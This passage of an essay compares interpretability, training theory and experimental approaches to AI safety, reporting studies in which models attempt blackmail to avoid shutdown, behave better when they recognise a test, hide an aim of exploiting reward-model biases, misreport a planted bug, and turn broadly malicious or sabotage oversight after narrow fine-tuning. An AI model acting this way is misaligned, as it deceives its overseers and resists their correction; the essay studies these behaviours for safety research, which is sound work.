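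Other computations bypass the J-space. After the model read a Spanish passage, the team swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked about a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. An auditor who reads the J-space therefore sees only some of what drives the model. Gurnee and colleagues accept that misbehaviour the model has practised enough might not appear there.

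They also tried the J-lens on safety tests. In one, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to company email and discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the readouts included "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". The team removed the directions for 28 tokens related to fakery and testing. The model then called the scenario a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none.

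So the model had a clean record on the original test partly because it recognised that it was being tested. It still refused in the great majority of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds. But the team had drawn its 28 tokens from readouts on the same six prompts, and an auditor with a new scenario would have to find the right tokens again. Deleting ideas about fakery might also have changed the model's behaviour in other ways.

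In another test, the model had a hidden aim, trained into it by other researchers, of exploiting biases in the system that scored its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even on unrelated prompts such as a multiplication problem, but never in the readouts of a model without the aim. The team knew the aim before choosing which words to count. An auditor who didn't know it would have to notice those two words in lists full of ordinary ones.

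The experiment closest to SLT's hope of "writing" a model changed what Claude Haiku 4.5 was disposed to say. The team interrupted the model partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on written reflections that drew on Anthropic's principles. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on transcripts in which a coding agent had planted a fake bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions related to ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22, so most of the improvement on this test depended on concepts that the training had added to the J-space. On a second benchmark, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement.

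The J-lens has limits that would matter in an audit. It can identify only concepts that have a single token, and it lists them without showing how they relate. The researchers can't make sense of some readouts, and no one can yet predict whether a given computation will go through the J-space.

### A full explanation or a useful tool

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, makes the ambitious camp's case for fully understanding neural networks. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A proper debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once, and Gao expects a full account of a network's mechanisms to do the same, especially when outputs alone cannot settle whether a model is scheming. He also argues that people who know why a safety method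 works are more likely to see when it will stop working, which matters if future AI looks very different from today's.

As evidence that the goal is approachable, Gao compares his team's recent circuits with earlier ones like the circuit for Mary and John. That circuit contained more than 1,500 channels (over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each), and it left out the layers that process each token separately. His team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

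These smaller circuits also pass a stricter test. The researchers replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average over all the pretraining text, instead of its average over the task's own prompts, which would preserve information the prompts share, such as that they contain two names. The main weakness of the comparison, which Gao acknowledges, is that his team trained new models with few connections, while the earlier circuit came from an ordinary model.

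Gao's next goal is to fully interpret GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, which would teach researchers how to do the same for GPT-2. He gives no dates and admits that full understanding "might not even be possible". Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has a clear way to measure progress, though it also shows how far there is to go. One supporter commenting on his post called the agendas promising in the sense that they could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

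The pragmatic camp has a different timetable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the next two to five (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering, but changed course partly because it was disappointed with the progress. According to Wiblin, Neel Nanda, a member of the team and a founder of the field, now thinks the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability is probably dead.

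The new approach is to pick a goal that matters for safety and find a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards it. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. If they are exploring without a task, they aim to pause after two weeks and ask what the work has made possible. In a companion post, Google DeepMind says it hopes the work will produce, among other things, a rigorous way to establish why a model took a harmful action.

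The team's experience with SAEs shows why it insists on this. It spent much of 2024 making SAEs rebuild activations more accurately, without knowing how accurate they needed to be. It learned more from testing them on practical tasks, and they did poorly on several. SAEs remained useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided they didn't justify the field's level of investment.

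Google DeepMind argues that the next researcher is likelier to have an effect by working on practical tasks than on ambitious work. Cotton-Barratt's formula requires this kind of marginal judgement. Google DeepMind does not say that ambitious work should stop, but it does say that such work should face the same practical tests. Gao would rather have the field value rigour for its own sake, because a method that helps with current tasks can fail on future models.

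The camps still differ mainly over two questions. The first is what happens when developers act on a tool's findings. If they train a model until a warning sign disappears, the model may learn to hide the sign and keep the behaviour. The supporter who spoke of ten years of effort argued that a deeper account would give developers better options for correcting the fault at its source. The second question is whether a full explanation is possible in principle. A critic who commented on Gao's post argued that a large model contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind, and that every answer about it would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network. The critic added that once the ambitious camp settles for answers that are merely well supported, its programme is hard to tell apart from the pragmatic one.

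### Why supporters rate the bet highly

Supporters can argue that mechanistic interpretability tests its claims on the model itself. For example, researchers tested the claim that Sonnet 4.5 represents a spider before it answers "8" by changing that representation and observing what happened. The claim is about one model and needs no theorem about a limit, although the method assumes that concepts correspond to directions. By contrast, applying SLT's free-energy formula to ordinary training is still a hypothesis.

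Mechanistic interpretability also produces results quickly. After the initial averaging, the J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, so a researcher can test an idea about a model the same day. Patterning, by contrast, needs a full retraining for each new target. With fast feedback, researchers can drop a bad idea after two weeks instead of two years, which makes a programme more likely to deliver something in time.

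The best evidence that the work can inform a release decision comes from Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5 before its deployment, which Google DeepMind uses as its main example. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Interpretability researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Although they only partly understood the model, they had shown that the zero rate was not reliable. The team notes that it is hard to be sure that such a change removes only the model's awareness of the test.

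The same research can also make models more capable. According to Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. A funder worried about the speed of AI progress would count some of these gains against the programme.

Interpretability tools could falsely reassure developers who are deciding whether to release a model. Finding "fake" in a model's readout is a reason to investigate, but its absence is only weak evidence of safety, since a model can do a great deal outside the J-space. Current tools are therefore better at giving developers a reason to delay a release than at showing that the release is safe.

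## The case for infinite-width and dynamical theories

Interpretability researchers start from a trained network. Before training one, a developer has to choose the learning rate (the step size η), the width of each layer and the size of the random starting weights. Engineers set many of these hyperparameters by trial and error. Simon and colleagues argue that theorists are beginning to replace the trial and error with calculations, and that these are the first pieces of a general science of training.

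Classical learning theory looked for guarantees that hold even in the worst case, but neural networks train and generalize better than those guarantees can explain. Simon and colleagues instead hope to accurately predict the typical case, focusing on quantities that combine many weights or many examples, such as the loss.

They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is possible, each with a parallel in physics. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom. Networks become simpler to describe as their size approaches infinity, as gases do. Several aggregate measurements follow simple empirical laws, of which scaling laws are the best known. Theorists can also work out the effect of some hyperparameters without solving the whole training process. Engineers similarly use the Reynolds number, which combines a pipe's diameter with the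 fluid's speed, density and viscosity, to predict whether the flow will be turbulent, although they cannot calculate the turbulent flow itself.

The remaining evidence is that very different networks end up alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise, and the internal representations of language models grow more similar to those of vision models as the language models improve. Simon and colleagues concede that this apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity. If the convergence is real, a theory developed on today's models is more likely to apply to future models, which matter most for safety.

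### Two limits of a very wide network

The smallest useful example is a network with one hidden layer of N units. Unit i computes a number h_i from the input, using its input weights w_i, and the output is a weighted sum:

f = v_1 h_1 + v_2 h_2 + … + v_N h_N

N is the width. In the standard setup, which most deep learning software uses by default, each h_i has size about 1, and the output weights v_i start as random numbers of size about 1/√N. Because the signs are random, most of the terms cancel, and f starts with size about 1 at any width.

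Now train the network on a single example with target y and loss ½(f − y)². The slope of the loss along v_i is (f − y)h_i, so one step of gradient descent changes v_i by −η(f − y)h_i. If only the output weights move, the output changes by

Δf = −η (f − y)(h_1² + h_2² + … + h_N²) ≈ −ηN (f − y)

The starting weights had random signs, but these changes all push the output the same way, so they add up instead of cancelling. After the step, the error is the old error multiplied by 1 − ηN. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 units, the multiplier is 0, and one step fits the example exactly. The same learning rate fails with 1,000 units because the multiplier is −9, so each step overshoots the target and makes the error nine times larger.

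With a rate of η/N everywhere, the output changes by a sensible amount, but the hidden units hardly move. The slope of the loss along w_i is proportional to v_i, which is tiny in a wide network, and the reduced rate shrinks the step further. A better fix gives each layer its own rate, and there are two well-known ways to do this. The table shows only how each quantity depends on N and η, and its last two columns give the change after one step.

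| Setup | Starting size of v_i | Rate for v_i | Rate for w_i | Change in output | Change in each hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/√N | η | η | ηN | η/√N |
| NTK | 1/√N | η/N | η | η | η/√N |
| μP | 1/N | η/N | ηN | η | η |

NTK stands for neural tangent kernel. In this setup each hidden unit changes by about η/√N, which vanishes as the network widens, yet the output still changes by about η, because N tiny changes all push it the same way. According to the Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, the same thing happens in deeper networks, where the weights between hidden layers move even less, by about 1/N. Since no parameter moves far, a straight-line approximation around the starting parameters θ_0 describes the network throughout training:

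f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0)

Here ∇f is the slope of the output along each parameter. Training becomes a linear problem that depends on the data only through the kernel

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ_0) · ∇f(x′; θ_0)

The kernel measures how much a step that corrects the output on example x also changes the output on x′. It stays fixed during training, so theorists can calculate how training proceeds and the average error on new data. Simon and colleagues show that the predicted errors closely match experiments on networks in this regime.

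The drawback of the NTK limit is that the network doesn't learn features. It fits the data by making small adjustments to random hidden units, which never come to detect anything new. Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* describes feature learning as what makes neural networks powerful, and Simon and colleagues say that NTK theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs. The theory may still describe some later stages of a model's development. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which is how developers do much of their safety training, takes place in a nearly linear regime.

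The maximal update parameterization (μP) lets a network keep learning features as its width grows. The output weights start about √N times smaller than in the other setups, so the initial output is close to zero. The learning rate for the input weights grows with the width, which compensates for their small gradients. Each hidden unit then changes by about η in one step, at any width.

*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) shows that NTK and μP are the two ends of a single scale. Karkada requires that the output change at a rate independent of width, that the change in every layer help reduce the loss, and that no layer's weights be effectively frozen. The only choice left is how strongly the network's hidden representations change, from the minimum (NTK) to the maximum (μP). At finite width, behaviour shifts smoothly between the two ends, but at infinite width the hidden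 representations change only at the μP end. His argument is informal and uses a linear network, but Yang and Hu had proved the main result rigorously in 2021, and Karkada's experiments on a small image classifier agree with it.

### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Under μP, none of the changes in a training step depends on the width, so a learning rate of 0.01 should have much the same effect in a narrow network as in a wide one. As networks widen, the curve of final loss against learning rate approaches a fixed shape, and the best learning rate approaches a fixed value. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compares this to scaling a sum of n random numbers. The multiplier that keeps the sum at a given size shrinks as n grows. But if the multiplier is written as α/√n, the right α is the same for every large n, and one can find it with little compute by using a small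 n.

In image classifiers with the standard setup, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten as hidden layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units. Under μP, the best rate for a network 128 units wide was also the best for one 8,192 units wide.

In practice, researchers search for good settings on a small copy of the model and then use them unchanged on the large one. The most ambitious trial used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The team made a copy with about 40 million parameters by cutting the width from 4,096 to 256, and tried many random combinations of settings on it. The search used 7 per cent as much compute as training the full model. With the copied settings, the full model reached a loss of 1.98 on held-out text, against 2.03 for a model trained with the original settings. It also scored about as well on a range of tests as the published GPT-3 model twice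 its size.

Some of the gain may come from other differences between the two models. Numerical problems forced the team to train the μP model at higher precision, and they later discovered that the other model used a different type of attention by mistake. A trial on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, is easier to interpret. Yang and colleagues tuned a smaller copy with 13 million parameters, using about as much compute in total as one full training run of BERT-large. With the settings copied over using μP, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. When they copied settings in the standard setup, training diverged.

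Not every setting carries over. The best amount of regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing its training data, depends on the size of the dataset as well as the model. A small copy is useful only if its best settings have stopped changing with width while its performance is still improving. If performance had stopped improving too, there would be no reason to train the large model. This pattern has not been fully explained, and Yang and colleagues called it a theoretical puzzle. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proved that the best learning rate settles at a non-zero constant, but only for networks without nonlinear functions. The approach also relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the unproven belief that practical networks are rough approximations to infinite ones.

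Developers can also do better with the standard setup than the calculation above suggests. In a doctoral thesis, Haas found that the best learning rates in the standard setup fall with width much more slowly than infinite-width theory had predicted. He traced this to the cross-entropy loss, which language models normally use instead of the example's squared error. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the output has an upper limit, however wrong the output is, so an overshoot does not lead to ever larger ones in the same way. He describes the standard setup, with one learning rate that developers retune at each size, as the dominant practice. Imbue, the AI company where Jamie Simon works, says in a blog post that μP is now used to train production-scale language models, but does not say how widely. μP is still the clearest case in which a theory of an infinite network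 gave engineers a usable recipe, but its benefit is only what it saves compared with retuning by hand.

### Learning one pattern at a time

Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Removing the nonlinear functions leaves a deep linear network, which for two layers is f(x) = W_2 W_1 x. It can represent only what a single matrix can, but it learns very differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved its training exactly in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*.

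The solution starts by splitting the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. In a dataset about living things, the strongest mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are small and suitably aligned with the modes, the network learns each mode independently. Let a be how much of a mode the network has learned so far. In a two-layer network, a is the product of one weight from each layer. Each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so when the two are equal

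da/dt = 2ηa(s − a)

where t counts training steps. Growth is slow while a is small, speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. With a single matrix the equation would be da/dt = η(s − a), and every mode would approach its final value at the same relative speed.

In an invented example, two modes have strengths 3 and 1, the learning rate is 0.001, and both modes start at 0.001. A single matrix would be about halfway through learning both modes by step 700. The two-layer network is halfway through the strong mode at about step 1,330, when it has learned little more than 1 per cent of the weak one, and it reaches halfway through the weak mode at about step 3,450. Its squared-error loss starts at 5, falls to about 0.5, and stays near there for a while before falling towards zero.

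These plateaus and sudden drops resemble those seen in ordinary networks, which often learn simple functions before complicated ones. Simon and colleagues report that smaller starting weights, more layers and noisier training all strengthen this tendency. The linear theory also applies in some more realistic settings. *Neural networks* (2023) describes deep linear networks as a good model of the training dynamics in some self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studies networks with nonlinear units by calculating how modules built from linear networks train.

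SLT also predicts learning in stages, but for a different reason. In SLT, a more complex solution takes over once there is enough data to justify its complexity. In a deep linear network, stages appear even with unlimited data, because gradient descent learns strong patterns faster than weak ones. Seeing a language model learn in stages is therefore not enough on its own to count as evidence for either theory.

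### Training at the edge of stability

The overshooting in the first example depends on curvature as well as width. For a loss of ½Sx², where x is a single parameter and S is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηS)x. If S is greater than 2/η, the multiplier is below −1, so x flips sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. At a curvature of 190 the swings shrink by a tenth each step, and at 210 they grow by a tenth. In the one-layer example, the curvature along the output weights was N, so a width of 1,000 was far too large for that learning rate.

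A real network's loss curves by different amounts in different directions of parameter space, and researchers call the largest curvature the sharpness. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and his co-authors trained networks on the whole dataset at every step and found that the sharpness usually rose to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there for the rest of training. They called this regime the edge of stability. Textbook theory instead suggests that training succeeds because the sharpness stays below 2/η.

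In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained a small vision transformer with a learning rate of 0.01. At around step 2,900, its sharpness reached 200. The parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the loss went up. Then the sharpness fell below 200 without any intervention, the swings died down, and the cycle began again. Over the long run, the loss kept falling.

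The explanation lies in a term that textbook analyses leave out. Suppose the parameters are swinging around a central point w along the sharpest direction u, and are currently a distance x from the centre. The slope of the loss there is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xS u + ½x² ∇S(w)

The first term is the ordinary slope at the centre. The second produces the swings, and it averages out because x is positive on one side and negative on the other. The last term does not average out, because x² is positive on both sides. Gradient descent moves against ∇S, the direction in which sharpness increases, so the swings push the network towards flatter regions, and larger swings push harder.

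Cohen and colleagues averaged over the swings and obtained an equation for the smoothed path of training, which they call the central flow:

dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ² ∇S(w)]

This is ordinary gradient descent in very small steps, with an added penalty on curvature. The quantity σ² is the average of x², and it sets the strength of the penalty. They found its value by requiring that the sharpness stay at 2/η when it would otherwise rise:

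σ² = 2 ∇S · (−∇L) / |∇S|²

The numerator is large when lowering the loss would quickly raise the sharpness, so a larger penalty is needed to keep the sharpness constant. No part of the formula was fitted to the training path. In the vision transformer, the formula correctly predicted the size of the swings, and the equation stayed close to the network's actual parameters, while gradient descent without the penalty drifted away. A version of the equation that handles several sharp directions at once worked on a variety of other networks. The central flow also gives a cleaner measure of progress, because the loss along it falls steadily even when the measured loss fluctuates.

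Few results in deep learning theory predict the path of a realistic network this precisely. However, the derivation is informal and covers only training on the full dataset at each step. Developers of large models use a small random batch at each step. Researchers have seen similar behaviour in that setting, but finding an equivalent equation is still an open problem. The account also does not explain why sharpness rises. Theorists have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, but not in realistic ones.

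The learning rate affects the path training takes as well as its speed, which is interesting for anyone who wants to influence what a network learns. Doubling the rate from 0.01 to 0.02 halves the sharpness that training can sustain, from 200 to 100, and so sends the network along a different path. Simon and colleagues list the effect of this change on the features a network learns as an open problem.

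### What supporters claim for safety

Simon and colleagues expect governments to need some form of AI regulation, and say that a technology is hard to regulate if nobody can describe it clearly. A theory that identified the important variables in large models would give regulators something definite to refer to. They also think people will need to oversee AI systems, and that an understandable theory would help.

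Their more developed argument is that a theory of training and mechanistic interpretability could help each other. They compare their theory to physics and interpretability to biology because meaning is hard to capture in equations. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes a picture of a dog from a picture of a cat, and a theory of aggregate quantities will not reveal which concepts a model uses. But interpretability researchers rely on assumptions they have not derived, such as that concepts correspond to directions in activation space or that only a few features are active at once. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. An auditor who uses sparse autoencoders could then know in advance which models the method is likely to fail on. Interpretability has already given theorists specific things to explain, such as the formation of induction heads.

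The three results above don't yet do any of this. They concern learning rates, the order in which a network learns patterns, and curvature, and none distinguishes an honest model from a deceptive one. The closest thing to a safety tool that Simon and colleagues mention is a group of data attribution methods that use the NTK. Wang and colleagues have said their patterning method is closely related to attribution, so the two programmes may already be converging on the same practical task.

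Most of the benefits that Simon and colleagues can point to today are gains in training efficiency, which a funder worried about the speed of AI progress might see as a drawback. Some of the programme's backers also have a main aim other than safety. Imbue, for example, says it supports the research because a better understanding of training would make AI systems easier to build openly and harder to monopolize.

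Simon and colleagues describe SLT researchers as sharing their goal, a fundamental theory of training that can support interpretability, but using different tools. They expect the two groups to borrow from each other. SLT researchers might borrow a treatment of the optimizer, since the free-energy formula contains no learning rate, yet at the edge of stability the learning rate helps determine which regions of the loss landscape a network can pass through.

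## The case for experiments without a general theory

A developer can choose a learning rate without any theory by training several small models at different rates, repeating each run from a few random starting points, and keeping the rate that gives the lowest loss. The experimental programme applies this method to every question about training, including what makes a model dishonest. Its supporters would spend additional funding on more such controlled runs.

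Engineers can use a regularity before anyone explains it. If a developer doubles both the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples the network processes per step) and halves the number of steps, training often follows nearly the same path. Simon and colleagues call this a rule of thumb, and theorists have since derived it by treating training as a continuous process with noise.

### Fitting a line on small runs

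Scaling laws are regularities of the same kind. Within one family of architectures, a model's final loss L on new data depends on the computing power C as

L = a C^(−b)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log a − b log C, which is a straight line. Researchers train models at several small budgets, plot the logarithms and fit a line to the points. The slope gives b and the intercept gives a. They can then extend the line to predict L at a larger budget.

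Suppose that runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute reach losses of 4.00, 3.20 and 2.56. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.8, so b is about 0.097. The line predicts a loss of 2.05 at 1,000 units and 1.64 at 10,000. A team that needs a loss of 1.8 would need about 3,800 units, or 38 times its largest run. Halving the loss takes about 1,300 times as much compute, so developers want the forecast before they pay for the run.

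The same method helps a team divide its budget between a bigger network and more data. Let N be the network's size and D the amount of data. Suppose small runs give a loss of 4/√N + 4/√D above some minimum (again invented), and training cost is roughly proportional to N × D. With a budget of 10,000, choosing N = 100 and D = 100 leaves the loss 0.8 above the minimum, while N = 400 and D = 25 leaves it 1.0 above. If the budget quadruples, the best plan doubles both N and D. Because of fitted laws of this type, developers increase data in proportion to the number of parameters.

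Nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, most based on structure in the data, but none can reliably predict the exponent of a realistic model. A developer who changes the architecture may therefore have to fit the law again.

A long extrapolation is also risky without an explanation. In the invented example, a curve that levels off at a loss of 1 fits the small runs almost as well as the pure power law.

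| Compute | Pure power law | Power law with a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 2.56 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 | 2.18 |
| 10,000 | 1.64 | 1.87 |

The two curves differ by 2 per cent at the largest run the team has done and by 14 per cent at the run it wants to do. Ordinary variation between runs could hide the 2 per cent gap.

For safety, the bigger limitation is that the law forecasts only an average loss, and not whether the next model will deceive its users.

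### Training in a narrow fault and looking for a broad one

A newer branch of the programme directly studies how models behave. Researchers alter the training data, then test the model on questions unlike those it trained on. In the best-known experiment, from 2025, Jan Betley and his co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing security holes that the user wasn't told about. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

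Their controls made the result more informative. One control dataset paired the same requests with secure code, and another kept the insecure code but had the users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class (Dubiński, Betley et al., *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley's group suggested that the model generalizes from what an answer implies about the assistant's intentions, and an assistant who helps a teacher need not be malicious.

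In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested how general the effect was. They wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set with three random seeds and gave the resulting models 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

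Training on wrong answers in any area made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model was trained only on scores for its own answers, without bad examples written by someone else. The OpenAI team took this as a hint that training had drawn on a concept of bad character that the model already had.

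After the model was trained on insecure code, fine-tuning it on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment on the team's tests. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Experimenters can use such tools without accepting a wider theory of what networks compute.

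Most of these datasets were artificial, and results on realistic data were milder. When the OpenAI team fine-tuned models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious.

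*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) predicted fine-grained differences in a model's alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning from its activations on the test questions before fine-tuning. The team also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better. They found no strong example, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to control generalization through the schedule alone.

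### Automating the search for fixes

If a fault can be scored, AI agents can look for a remedy by trial and error. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports such a search for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), in small open models with about two to seven billion parameters. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each trial, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model, and the agents shared their results.

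Each fault had three to five public benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method covered:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.40 to 0.85 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a low share on one benchmark reduced it more than it would have reduced an ordinary average. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43.

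The agents never saw the test questions and could not train the model on a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted the work, the winning methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. On another benchmark, which the agents had not optimized for, the top method beat the original model for all ten faults. The gains mostly held up when an AI auditor invented new scenarios and questioned the models over several turns, and carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

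For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the faults. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults and had up to eight hours to develop a proposal, which the team then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

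Chen and colleagues caution against reading this as a contest. The agents continually revised their ideas after seeing a score, which the humans could not do. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals 20 per cent, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues conclude that people could choose the benchmarks and refine the promising methods that agents find, which would affect whom a funder needs to hire.

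"Preserving capability" also needs a qualification, because instruction-following scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed the check because it had too few test questions to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

The team also ran an experiment closer to what a leading developer would need. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training, and allowed Sonnet to change only the training data. In about 60 hours Sonnet tried more than 50 datasets. The best had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 per cent on an audit covering all ten faults, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. Because the search had optimized for that same audit, the score is probably somewhat inflated.

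### What the experimenter gains and lacks

These studies show why the programme appeals to a funder with little time. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run and learns within an hour or so whether an idea worked. The experiments can use the models that developers actually sell, or early versions of them, so a useful result can be applied with little adaptation. They also require few assumptions. An experimenter must assume that her tests resemble the situations in which the model will later act, but not that training resembles Bayesian learning, that a network is nearly infinite, or that concepts are directions in activation space.

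Dubiński and colleagues showed how that assumption can fail. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, a remedy that other researchers had proposed for emergent misalignment. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. But the standard test missed misalignment that appeared when the team added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training data. With that instruction, the rate rose to 25 per cent, and it was 22 per cent when only a fifth of the mixture was insecure code.

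Further training on harmless conversations worked better. After 10,000 examples, the Python format produced misaligned answers only 0.41 per cent of the time, although that was still about ten times the rate without the format.

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to claim to be Hitler when a prompt has a certain format. Without inoculation, the model did so 31 per cent of the time. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of their models almost never did. But using that instruction in a prompt brought the persona back nearly every time, and an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought it back, at lower but substantial rates. With a different inoculation prompt, only close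 paraphrases had this effect. The team presents these results as examples of what can happen, since it cannot predict the outcome for other prompts.

The programme's main weakness is that a search gives the developer a method and a score, but no way to predict which new situations will undo the fix. Experimenters found these failures only because they guessed which prompts to try. A developer whose training data contain a few bad examples among millions would not know what to guess. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and their agents can't work on a fault that nobody knows how to measure.

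In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours seen in those incidents, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests should catch the same fault if it recurs, but they don't help predict new ones.

### A theory of data instead

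Some critics of deep learning theory think it lacks an explanation of the data. No learner can generalize on arbitrary data, so a network that generalizes well must be exploiting structure that its training examples share with new ones. Images, sounds and texts have such structure. For example, word frequencies in many languages follow a power law. On this view, theorists have worked hard on networks and optimizers but still have little to say about the largest models because most of the complexity is in the training data.

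The emergent-misalignment experiments give this argument some support. Betley's two insecure-code datasets had the same answers and differed only in the users' stated reasons, yet the models trained on them behaved very differently on the standard questions. A theory of the network could not predict that difference without also explaining what a request for classroom examples has in common with other text in which people act in good faith.

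Simon and colleagues reply that we need both a theory of the structure in the data and a theory of how a network learns it, and they count both as parts of learning mechanics. They admit that the theory of data is an open problem, and that nobody yet knows which statistics of natural data a predictive theory should include.

The experiments also support this reply. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the same educational dataset with the same settings, then asked the standard questions in a classroom framing. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 0.3 per cent, so the effect of the data also depends on the model. A defender of the data view could answer that the models differ because their earlier training data differed. To test whether the difference comes from that data or from the models' design, researchers would have to train both architectures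 from scratch on identical text, which would be far more expensive than the fine-tuning runs that make this programme attractive.

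## Do results proved in a limit hold for real networks?

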